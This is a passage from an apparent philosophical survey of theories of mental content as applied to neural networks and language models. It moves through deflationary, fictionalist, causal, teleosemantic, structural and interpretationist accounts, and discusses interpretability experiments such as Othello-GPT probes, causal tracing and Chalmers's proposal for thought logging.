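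Other etiological arguments deny that models have mental states because they have the wrong kind of history. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text lacks communicative intent because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the argument to Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill but doesn't depict him. Their reply leaves the argument unproved but does not refute it. They say that a model might learn to represent people's intentions while predicting what they write, or from human feedback, and that nobody yet knows which histories a mind requires.

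Their own proposal, "modest inflationism", is that models may have beliefs in an undemanding sense. Following Fodor, they count an internal state as a belief that p if it has the right causal powers and p as its content. Someone who denies that internal states have content will reject this account, so it cannot be used against her. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) holds that some states of language models have truth conditions, but leaves open whether those states guide behaviour consistently enough across different prompts to count as beliefs.

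### When the denial spreads

The dilemma about competing explanations applies to two of the most common reasons for denying content to networks. The first is that the content is indeterminate. "The answer is known" and "this name is familiar" fit the results of the same interventions equally well, so perhaps the features mean neither. But Kripke's sceptic raised the same problem for a person doing addition. The second is that content is causally idle, because the weights and the prompt already fix the probability of every output. But if physical causes are enough to fix what a brain does, content is causally idle there too.

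A researcher who relies on either reason alone should deny content to thoughts too. If Boghossian is right that either thoughts and sentences both have content or neither does, she must then also deny content to her own sentences. This returns her to global denial, so she needs one of the defences that Devitt and Wright worked out for it.

She might answer that brains have something extra, such as an evolutionary history or sensory contact with the world, that narrows down what their states mean. This would let her deny content to networks without denying it to brains. But her reason would then be that networks lack the extra thing, and she would have to show both that they lack it and that content requires it.

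### Beliefs without separate parts

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave an argument about networks that applies to people only if human memory works like the networks they describe. They defended that conditional but took no position on whether memory works that way.

Ramsey and colleagues begin with the everyday view that beliefs are separate states that have content and cause things, which they call propositional modularity. A person can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry forgets that the car keys are in the refrigerator. It also makes sense to ask which belief led to a conclusion. Inspector Clouseau might infer that the butler is lying because he believes that the village hotel is closed, or because he believes that the morning train is out of service. Even if he has both beliefs, perhaps only one of them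 led to the inference.

They then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" and "cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true ones and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. It also correctly judged "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training. They trained a second network on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no part of it held the added proposition. Since every weight helps to store many propositions, they argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. They conclude that if human memory is like this, nothing in anyone's head is a belief, and the idea of belief should be discarded,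 as chemists discarded phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released.

Ramsey and colleagues describe each of their networks as storing, as a whole, the information that dogs have fur. Their argument therefore counts against the claim that some part of a network is its belief about dogs, but not against the claim that the network represents something.

Several critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of activity across the hidden units, since each proposition produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence. This is a good reason not to call an activation pattern a standing belief, but it does not count against the more common claim in interpretability that a pattern represents something while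 it lasts.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that distributed networks have no separate part for each proposition, but argues that a representation spread over many units can still have effects of its own. She points out that geneticists say a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, though the chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also cites a simple distributed network by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation.

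Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering a hidden code with separate parts would seriously undermine their argument. Interpretability researchers have since found something like this in some cases. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" and "Texas" groups separately to see what each contributed to "Austin", which is close to the kind of question that Ramsey and colleagues said made no sense. But these groups are temporary activity, and their labels name places, not propositions. The experiment does not show that the weights store the fact that Dallas is in Texas in a separate place.

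### Content as a useful fiction

Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, considers the view that the representations cognitive scientists ascribe to brains are useful fictions. Its appeal is that scientists could keep talking about representations without anyone having to explain how a physical state comes to have content. Sprevak objects that fictionalists still face that problem, and that fictional representations cannot provide the explanations that cognitive science needs.

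Toon defends a fictionalist view of everyday talk about the mind, using Kendall Walton's account of metaphor. Someone who says that George's money troubles are a heavy burden pretends that they are objects he has to carry, and thereby reports real facts about his overdrawn account and sleepless nights. Similarly, someone who says "Tom believes that the train leaves at 12.03" pretends that Tom has a notebook in his head, and thereby reports that he hurries to the platform at 12.02. If we extend this view to networks, someone who says "this direction represents Texas" would be pretending that the direction is something like a word, and reporting which texts activate it and which outputs it promotes. Those facts make "Texas" a better choice than "Oklahoma".

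Critics charge that fictionalism about the mind defeats itself, because pretending seems to require imagining or making believe, which are mental states with content. Toon thinks this charge is more serious for fictionalists than for people who simply deny that there are beliefs, because fictionalists also tell us to treat beliefs as a fiction. He replies that pretence is a public activity with rules and need not involve any particular state of mind. For example, an actor at the end of a long tour may be thinking about his weekend while he is still pretending to be a police inspector.

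Toon can say this because he holds that public representations, such as speech and maps, get their content from social norms, and that only the content of inner representations is fictional. He therefore rejects Boghossian's assumption that either thoughts and sentences both have content or neither does. He admits that he has no theory of public meaning. His reply also won't help anyone who became a fictionalist because of Kripke's sceptic, since the sceptic would ask which rule a community's norms enforce.

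A fictionalist about networks needs none of this, because researchers do the pretending and her view doesn't limit the content of their imaginings. Toon quotes an objection that Adams and Aizawa raised against Dennett: if the content of Mike's attitude depends on Ike's, "whence comes the content of Ike's attitude?" If Mike is a network and Ike is a researcher, the question is how human thoughts get their content, which everyone has to answer. Even when one language model labels another's features, people read and interpret the labels. The fictionalist faces the charge of self-defeat only if her reason for calling network content a fiction also applies to people.

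Sprevak's objection that fictions cannot explain real events is harder to avoid. A fictional representation of Texas cannot make a model answer "Austin", just as Sherlock Holmes cannot catch a real thief. The fictionalist has to say that real causes explain the answer, and that the word "Texas" helps people keep track of them. A deflationist would say the same, without adding that the label is literally untrue.

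Fictionalism about a network's internal states also differs from fictionalism about the characters that chatbots play. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats these characters as fictions that the model generates, and recommends that interpretability researchers distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, discuss Jonathan Birch's view that the characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. Both views are compatible with robust content inside the model. A novelist who invents a Texan uses real knowledge of Texas, and a model could likewise produce a fictional Texan using a direction that really represents Texas.

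## Theories on which network states have robust content

If a direction in a network really represents Texas, then something makes it represent Texas rather than Oklahoma or the word "Texas". Naturalistic theories of content try to explain this using facts that can be stated without mentioning meaning, such as causes, probabilities and histories of selection. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein take five conditions from these theories and argue that language models meet all of them. The conditions are that a system's states carry information about the world, help cause its behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

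The five conditions come from rival theories, so theorists can agree that a state meeting all of them represents something but disagree about what it represents.

### The frog and the fly

The visual state that makes a frog snap its tongue at prey might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. Nearly every time this state helped the frog's ancestors eat, the target fit all three descriptions, so this history does not obviously favour any one of them.

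Karen Neander took the toad's state to represent a small, dark, moving thing. Toads with states that such objects reliably cause were better at hunting flies, so on her view the states have the function of responding to those objects. Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the systems that use the state. The frog's stomach benefits only if the tongue brings it food, so her theory favours "food" as the content. Nicholas Shea asks why frogs kept the habit of snapping. According to Williams (2025) in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Shea's answer is that the habit persisted because the little black things were flies, or were nutritious, not because they were little and black.

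Neander's and Shea's accounts disagree about a frog that snaps at a black pellet. On Neander's account the frog's state is accurate, even though the pellet isn't food, while on Shea's the state is wrong. People could agree on all the facts about the frog's nervous system and evolutionary history and still disagree about whether it made a mistake. Frances Egan uses this kind of indeterminacy to argue for a deflationary account. A robust realist has to show that one answer is right, or accept that the state's content is real but coarse, covering flies and food without distinguishing them.

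### Information

Fred Dretske defined information in terms of probability in 1981. On his definition, a state carries the information that p exactly when the probability of p given that state is 1, under suitable background conditions. In this sense, smoke carries information about fire, and mumps carries information about a virus.

By this definition, a state carries the information that p only when p is true, so the information it carries can never be false. Dretske therefore distinguished representing from carrying information. On his account, a state represents that p if it carried the information that p at the end of a learning period, and it can later occur when p is false. It is hard to say when a person finishes learning what dogs look like, but a network's training usually stops at a definite point and its weights then stay fixed, so the theory suits networks better in this respect.

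On some informational theories, a state carries the information that p only if it makes p certain. A network's states rarely do this, even at the end of training. Some philosophers have relaxed the definition so that a state only has to raise the probability of p, but then it carries information about a great many things. An activation that makes it likely that a text is about Texas may also make it likely that the text mentions oil or comes from an American website. The relaxed theory needs a further way to determine which of these is the activation's content.

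Information is always information that something is the case, so Dretske's theory gives states truth conditions, such as that the text concerns Texas. It is less clear how, on this theory, a state could simply refer to Texas.

### A network that learned Othello

Researchers use probes to look for information in networks. One of the best-known results involves Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without describing the rules or the board. The model learned to give legal moves a high probability, although the game has far too many positions to memorise. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, and the probes had an error rate of 1.7%.

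The activations therefore carried information about the board, but this does not show that the model used it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might have preserved only the list of moves. A probe that had learned the rules of Othello during its training could then have computed the board from that list.

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations so that the probe's output for a square changed. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for boards that no legal game can reach. This is strong evidence that the states the probes read contribute to the model's predictions.

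Lin and colleagues later reported, in 2024, that Othello-GPT gets from the board to a move partly through a patchwork of thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles of the game. In the same year, Vafa and colleagues developed stricter tests of whether a model has recovered the system that generated its training sequences. They found that models which did well on existing tests varied in how coherent their internal models were. These results count against the claim that Othello-GPT worked out the game as a whole. They count much less against the claim that it tracks the squares, since even narrow rules must be applied to something.

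The content of the states is harder to determine. The training data contained no discs or boards, so a state the researchers label "D3 is black" might be only about which sequences of moves are possible. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves describe the rules of Othello as essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical. They doubt that a model of the game is enough to show that networks model physical processes.

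### Asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor accepted that content depends on causes, and tried to specify which causes count. On his theory, a concept refers to things of a certain kind if it is a law that those things cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because they do. For example, a mule painted to look like a zebra may cause someone to think "zebra". Painted mules would not cause this thought if zebras did not, but zebras would still cause it if the person learned to recognise painted mules. Because the dependence runs only one way, the concept refers to zebras, and applying it to a mule is a mistake.

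The theory accounts only for reference to things and properties. Truth conditions have to come from how concepts combine, as concepts of Dallas, Texas and containment might combine into the claim that Dallas is in Texas.

Fodor also required representations to help cause behaviour, and to do so in patterns that make sense as reasoning. Interventions like those on Othello-GPT show that some states in networks help cause the networks' behaviour. The evidence about reasoning is more mixed, partly because of the "reversal curse", in which language models handle "A is B" competently but fail with "B is A".

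Goldstein and Levinstein argue that even a language model trained only on text has a causal connection with cats, because cats cause people to write about them and this text causes the model's activations. They add that a representation need not be caused by what it represents. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

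These replies establish a connection with the world, but Fodor's condition also requires that the "Texas" direction's response to text depend on its response to Texas, and the dependence may be the reverse. Texas affects the direction only through text, so if the direction stopped responding to text, Texas would no longer affect it. But if Texas vanished, the same texts would still activate the direction. By Fodor's test, the direction would then refer to a kind of text.

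A defender of the theory can say that no particular words matter. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same core features of Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and such texts have their subject in common. This is good evidence that the direction does not represent the word "Texas", but weaker evidence that it represents Texas, because it is also consistent with the direction representing text about Texas.

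### Functions from evolution or training

Teleosemantic theories explain content by history rather than by laws, as Fodor does. For Neander, a perceptual state represents the feature it has the function of responding to, and it has this function because responding to that feature helped earlier animals survive. For Millikan, a state represents the condition that must hold for the systems that use it to do their job in the way that led to their selection. Millikan's theory gives states truth conditions, such as that there is food here now. Neander's theory identifies a kind of object or feature, and adding that something of this kind is present gives a truth condition.

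Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training, like evolution, is a process of selection. Weights that reduce the error in a network's predictions tend to persist, as do traits that increase an animal's fitness. Mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm moves each weight in a direction that lowers the error. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this difference unimportant because both processes create a distinction between normal and abnormal functioning.

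That seems right, but it leaves open what training selected a particular direction for. Natural selection works on populations in which some animals have a trait and others lack it. A training run usually adjusts all the weights of one network together, so some directions may be by-products of changes that lowered the error for other reasons. An intervention on the finished network shows what a direction does now, which is only indirect evidence of why it is there. To find out why, researchers would have to look at earlier stages of training or repeat the training under different conditions.

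### Structural correspondence

A map represents a region partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Structural theories extend this idea to internal states. A set of states corresponds to a set of things if one can pair each state with a thing so that a relation among the states preserves a relation among the things. The two relations can be quite different. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, certain cells are active when the rat is in certain places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so joint activity in the brain corresponds to closeness on the ground.

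Many correspondences of this kind exist in language models. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that words for similar colours produced similar activations in models that had learned only from text. The match with a standard map of perceived colour was modest but statistically significant. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in Llama-2 models along which the activations for historical events are ordered by date. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of symbols, with examples that showed which positions counted as north and east. The model could then identify south and west.

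Such correspondences are easy to find. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Most structural theorists therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence. Williams, following Shea, divides this requirement into two parts. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well this relation matches the one outside.

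There is some evidence of such sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when language models answer questions about capital cities, certain layers add a particular vector, which turns a state that would have produced "Poland" into one that produces "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to states for other countries promoted "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this cannot be the whole mechanism. Still, the results suggest that the models use a relation between vectors rather than a list of separate country and capital pairs.

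A structure by itself determines neither truth conditions nor definite reference, since many sets of things can have the same structure. If something else determines which state stands for which thing, the structure can represent, correctly or incorrectly, how those things are related. For example, when two points on a map stand for Dallas and Austin, the distance between the points represents how far apart the cities are.

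### How much structure can settle

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, measured how far a network's own structure fixes what its parts represent. The small networks in the study classified images of handwritten digits and had ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tested whether the weights alone were enough to tell which one stood for 7.

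Lässig computed how similar the incoming weights of each pair of output neurons were, which gave a 10 × 10 table for each network, and averaged the tables of five networks with known labels to make a reference table. For each of ten further networks, Lässig tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the output neurons and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference. The chosen ordering identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, but only 38% of neurons in networks trained without it, where guessing would give 10%.

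The method needs several neurons to compare. With only two, it does no better than chance, because their similarity stays the same if they are swapped. In another test, a decoder estimated how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image. It did best on networks trained without dropout, explaining about 84% of the variation in distance.

Lässig concludes that in the dropout networks the structure completely determines what each output neuron represents, within the context of the experiment. That context includes the assumption that the ten neurons represent the ten digits, so the search only has to match neurons to digits. People also supplied the labels of the reference networks. Lässig expects that a more general decoder could infer the context as well, and reports 99.8% accuracy in telling whether a dropout network had learned digits or images of clothing. But people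 had labelled those two options too. A decoder can use the weights to choose the right item from a list even if the weights don't determine that the neuron represents that item rather than something else with the same structure.

The 38% result is a difficulty for the view that structure alone fixes content. The networks trained without dropout classified digits almost exactly as well as the others. On a purely structural theory, their output neurons would have less definite contents despite doing the same job. It seems more natural to say that each neuron stands for a digit because of the job it does, and that structure sometimes reveals which digit.

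### Task functions and success

According to Shea, a state's content depends on how the state helps a system perform a task. A task is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that has been stabilised by natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Many representations, in his view, are internal states whose relations to the world, such as correlation or structural correspondence, the system can exploit. These relations, and the internal processes in which the states interact, help the system perform the task. A state represents the condition whose relation to the state explains how the system performs the task.

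On Shea's theory, correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Representations therefore have correctness conditions, which are truth conditions when the state describes the world. In his reply to critics of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea says he sets beliefs and desires aside. A network could therefore satisfy his theory without believing anything.

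The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that the theory attributes representations to systems too simple to have them. Shea accepts that it applies to some cases in which scientists could explain the behaviour without mentioning representations. He states the robust reading clearly when he says that representations "are not posited, they are discovered". He compares them to natural selection, which occurs among moths in a dark forest even if predators are enough to explain why most of the moths are dark.

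Not every successful system has representations, however. A frog can wipe an irritant from many parts of its body even after an experimenter has destroyed its brain. Shea says that if it does this with a collection of direct reflexes, it succeeds without representing anything. Similarly, if a language model does addition with many separate heuristics, each leading directly from a pattern in the numbers to an answer, perhaps nothing in the model represents the sum. Researchers have to examine the mechanism to find out, since the answers would be the same either way.

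### The world, the text or the next token

The frog's problem arises in a new form for language models, because pre-training, the first and longest phase of their training, rewards them only for predicting the next token of existing text. The "Texas" direction might represent the state of Texas, texts about it, or merely which tokens are likely to come next.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can learn only form. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders. Because it has never encountered a coconut, it seems to have no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world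 produces such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. This shows how text could lead to thoughts about coconuts, but only if the octopus can already form hypotheses about things other than signals.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how vectors could refer to things in the world without depending on people to interpret them. They find five notions of grounding in the literature and argue that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, bears on this question. Linking a word to an image inside the same system is not referential grounding, because it connects one representation to another.

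In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that a state has to meet two conditions. It must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying this information was useful. Cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting these conditions. A model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels if what the pixels showed didn't matter in its training.

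Williams uses an example to show why the kind of training matters. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is a mistake if the model's task is to name capitals, but correct if its task is to predict what people write. Since pre-training responds only to what people write, Williams concludes that a model with no other training has the task of predicting text.

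In further training for chatbots, people compare answers, and the weights are adjusted using a reward based on their preferences. If the raters prefer true answers, this process favours internal states that help to produce them. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, thinks this gives the model a task that depends on how the world is. On that account, the output "Warsaw" would now be a mistake.

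This argument is weakened by the fact that raters reward the answers they approve of, whether or not those answers are true. A rater who has not heard about Kraków will reward "Warsaw". Approval and truth usually go together, as small dark things and food do for the frog, so the question is again which of them explains why the model's habits persisted. Frogs got no nourishment from swallowing pellets, but a model earns the full reward for a false answer that convinces the raters. "What raters will accept" is therefore a more serious rival to truth than "small dark thing" is to food. Training that rewarded only sums that a program had confirmed were correct would favour truth more clearly.

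A model that has only been pre-trained could still represent the world as a means of predicting text. Williams gives the example of a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real relations between countries and capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it most plausible that pre-training produces such states in domains with strict rules, like board games. They are more tentative about this argument than about the one for further training.

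Williams proposes an experiment to tell whether a model uses facts about the world or only the statistics of words. The two sometimes differ, as when the city name that appears most often with "Australia" is probably "Sydney", though the capital is Canberra. Researchers could change the positions of countries and cities in activation space to better match either the real capitals or the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's performance more. For a model with only pre-training, performance would mean predicting probable text, even when the text is false.

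Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activation for a city away from the city's true coordinates. The models became much worse at saying which country the city was in. Pushing the activation towards the true coordinates helped only a little. Williams's two reservations are that the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only on prediction, and that they did not compare the effect with that of disturbing the word statistics. The experiment shows that the models use something that matches geography, but this could still be a pattern in how people write about places.

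Even if a network's states have content, people may have no word for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content may be partly or wholly "alien", since training could lead a model to track features of the world that people do not distinguish. If so, a direction labelled "Texas" is robustly about something, but "Texas" is only the nearest English word for it. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

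### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns each of three requirements that many of these theories share into an experiment. A pattern of activations h represents a property Z, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if h carries information about Z, the system uses this information in its task, and h could misrepresent Z.

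The test for information is a probe that predicts Z on inputs outside its training data. In mathematical terms, it shows that the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

is high. H(Z) measures how uncertain one is about Z before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) how uncertain one remains afterwards.

To test whether a network uses information about a property Z, researchers alter its activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about Z, while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings as before. If the network uses the information, it should then make errors that losing the information would explain. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the intervention makes the two equally likely, this is evidence that the model was using the subject's grammatical number. If the model switches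 to "was", the intervention has disturbed something else.

The test for misrepresentation works like the one for grammatical number that Millière and Buckner describe. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If shifting its activations towards "noun" makes it more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, its original state misrepresented the word.

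Changing the information about one property without affecting others is difficult because one vector carries information about many properties. A popular method removes a property by eliminating variation in the activations along every direction that a simple probe can use to detect it. Harding points out that this can also change what probes detect about other properties. Researchers cannot check every other property, so they have to choose those that might provide a rival explanation. When two properties always occur together and no intervention separates them, Harding allows that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the state represents.

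The results of these tests are compatible with both the robust and the deflationary reading. Harding stipulates the task and a measure of how good each output is, rather than looking for a task the system has independently of human interpretation. She adds that researchers would need these tests even if no such independent task existed. A deflationist can therefore accept every result. A realist who wants to use the results must also argue that the stipulated task is the system's own, for instance because training stabilised it.

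*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to one task at a time makes claims about it less general, and so less useful in explanations. It also drops the misrepresentation requirement, as does *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which finds it redundant for its own purposes. Dropping the requirement is compatible with holding that representations can be wrong. But in cases like the frog's, the theories differ mainly over what counts as an error, so an experiment that doesn't look for errors is unlikely to favour any of them.

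### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of a man. This "Swampman" walks and talks like the original, but has no ancestors and has never learned anything. None of his states has content on Millikan's and Neander's theories, or on Dretske's, which requires a learning period. Fodor's theory bases content only on laws and dependences, and structural theories base it only on correspondences, so Swampman's lack of a past makes no difference on either. Many people find it hard to believe that a being who talks sensibly about his house is not thinking about anything. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that his states acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback.

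A historical theorist can say that when a network's weights are copied, their functions pass to the copy, even though the copy has never been through training. Unlike a network whose weights arose by chance, the copy has its weights because training produced them in the original, much as an animal has a heart because hearts were useful to its ancestors. The theorist has good reason to say this, because nearly everyone who uses a language model uses a copy. If content did not survive copying, a direction could represent Texas on one machine while the same direction represented nothing on another.

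The true counterpart of Swampman is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku exactly, which is extremely unlikely but possible. A network with these weights would also answer "Austin", and would answer "Sacramento" after the same intervention. On a historical theory, however, its "Texas" features would represent nothing. Nobody could discover this by examining the network, since the two files are identical. If such a theory is correct, researchers need evidence about where the weights came from, in addition to activations and interventions, to establish what a state represents.

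Shea's answer is harder to apply here, because a model in use often has fixed weights and so does not learn from feedback. However, Harding notes that selection also acts on populations of models, since people soon abandon the less successful ones. If people kept the swamp network running because its answers were good, its states might in time acquire functions.

The case also raises the question of what robust content explains. The trained network and the swamp network print "Austin" for the same physical reasons. If only one of them has states with content, then content is not needed to explain why either printed that word. A historical theorist can reply that content explains why the trained network's answers are so often true, which in the swamp network would be an enormous coincidence. This explains a record of success, but researchers who say that a model answered "Austin" because it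 represented Texas are usually explaining a single answer.

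## Content assigned by the best overall interpretation

Interpretationists start with the whole system, whereas the theories of content discussed so far start with a single state, such as the "Texas" direction, and explain what makes it about Texas. They hold that a system believes that Dallas is in Texas if the interpretation that makes best sense of the system includes that belief. An interpretation is a complete assignment of beliefs and desires and, for speakers, of meanings. Whether any one direction has content is a further question, which may have no definite answer.

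### Making sense of Karl

Donald Davidson set out the idea in 1973 by imagining someone who has to interpret a speaker of an unknown language from his behaviour alone. Suppose the speaker accepts a sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry. The sentence may mean that it is raining, or that it is dry if he is always wrong about the weather. Davidson rules out the second option with a principle of charity, which requires the interpreter to choose meanings and beliefs that make the speaker mostly consistent and, by her own standards, mostly right. The speaker can still make mistakes, but only if he and the interpreter agree about most things. Davidson thought that we have no reason to ascribe beliefs to a creature that nobody could interpret in this way.

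David Lewis replied a year later with the case of a man named Karl. The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including what happens in his brain, and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Roughly, she should ascribe the beliefs and desires that we would have in Karl's place, and they should make his actions reasonable. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) called this statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", because Karl belongs to a kind whose other members matter too. It is unclear what the other members of a chatbot's kind are. They might be copies with the same weights, or all models of the same design.

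In Daniel Dennett's version, anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict by taking the "intentional stance" has beliefs and desires. Someone takes this stance towards a chess computer when they predict its moves by asking what a player who wanted to win would do.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies interpretationism to language models that use new names. In one case, a model calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight." If the model intends the two names to be equivalent, that explains both what it writes and how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald think this explanation is easier to give than one based on the details of the model's implementation.

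### Robust in some respects, deflationary in others

Interpretationists ascribe contents with truth conditions from the start, because their evidence consists of actions and accepted sentences, and a single concept explains neither. For example, the belief that Dallas is north of Austin, together with a desire to be in Dallas, explains why someone drives north from Austin, but the concept *Dallas* alone does not. Fodor first explains what concepts refer to and then has to combine them into something true or false. Interpretationists start with the whole content and require only that its parts give it the right truth conditions.

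The view is robust in that a system can have beliefs that nobody has tried to ascribe to it. The system determines which interpretation fits best, so a researcher can get it wrong. A system's beliefs also need not depend on its history. The swamp network, whose weights match those of Claude 3.5 Haiku by chance, behaves exactly as the original does, so an interpretationist who considers only behaviour must ascribe the same beliefs to both.

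In other respects the view is closer to a deflationary one. To have a belief is just to be interpretable in a certain way, which requires no special underlying relation to Dallas. The standards for a good interpretation also include what the interpreters themselves find true and reasonable, and several interpretations may fit equally well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the lesson of this tradition is that no assignment of meanings and beliefs is ever uniquely correct.

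Beliefs and desires can also compensate for each other. In Williams's example, Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and a language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model may want to state the truth and have a false belief about Poland, or it may want to predict what people write and have a true belief about that. Both interpretations make the output reasonable. Lewis's interpreter could choose between such interpretations of Karl by asking what she would want in his place, but this helps little with a network that has no needs like hers.

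### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, turns Karl's problem into a research programme. He argues that researchers need to identify the propositions an AI system represents, as well as its active concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, such as belief, desire, or a degree of confidence, because believing that there is a war differs from having war as a goal.

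In his version of the problem, the interpreter starts from computational facts: a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Researchers have almost all of these facts for a network, whereas nobody could collect the equivalent facts about Karl's brain.

The long-term aim is "thought logging", in which one system lists another's attitudes as they change. In Chalmers's example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A complete log may be impossible, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log could record only active judgements or only the most important attitudes. Chalmers would also like the log to include the system's reasons and the mechanisms behind each attitude.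 Without the mechanisms, a network that adds by the "clock" method and one that adds by the "pizza" method could have identical logs.

Chalmers thinks thought logging should be possible because a complete theory of content, combined with the computational facts, would yield the system's attitudes. He admits that no such theory exists. Most current theories rely on the information a state carries, on its use, or on both. He thinks information-based theories work well for perception but less well for concepts like *democracy*, while use-based theories often leave the content indeterminate.

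His defence of propositional explanations does not depend on robust content, so a deflationist could agree with all of it. He accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict a network's behaviour better. But he argues that propositional explanations are useful because people can understand them, and because they give reasons and reveal generalisations that the algorithm obscures.

### What existing methods can log

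In causal tracing, one of the four methods Chalmers examines, researchers find which internal states matter for a particular fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-J the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original activations one place at a time to see where doing so brought "Paris" back. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those in the last layer at the final token. After they edited the weights in that middle layer to favour "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower.

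The other methods are probes, sparse autoencoders and chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives Chalmers's main verdicts.

| Method | Evidence for the content | What it can log | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Effects on the output | Facts that researchers choose in advance | Results depend on the wording of the prompt |
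| Probes | Correlation with known facts, sometimes checked by intervention | Propositions that researchers choose in advance | Researchers must already know the right answers, and goals are hard to probe for |
| Sparse autoencoders | The inputs that activate a feature and its effects on the output | Mostly concepts, with no list needed in advance | Nothing shows how concepts combine into propositions |
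| Chain of thought | The model's own sentences | Propositions and attitudes in plain language | The sentences often misdescribe the computation or omit much of it |

### Encoding a whole proposition

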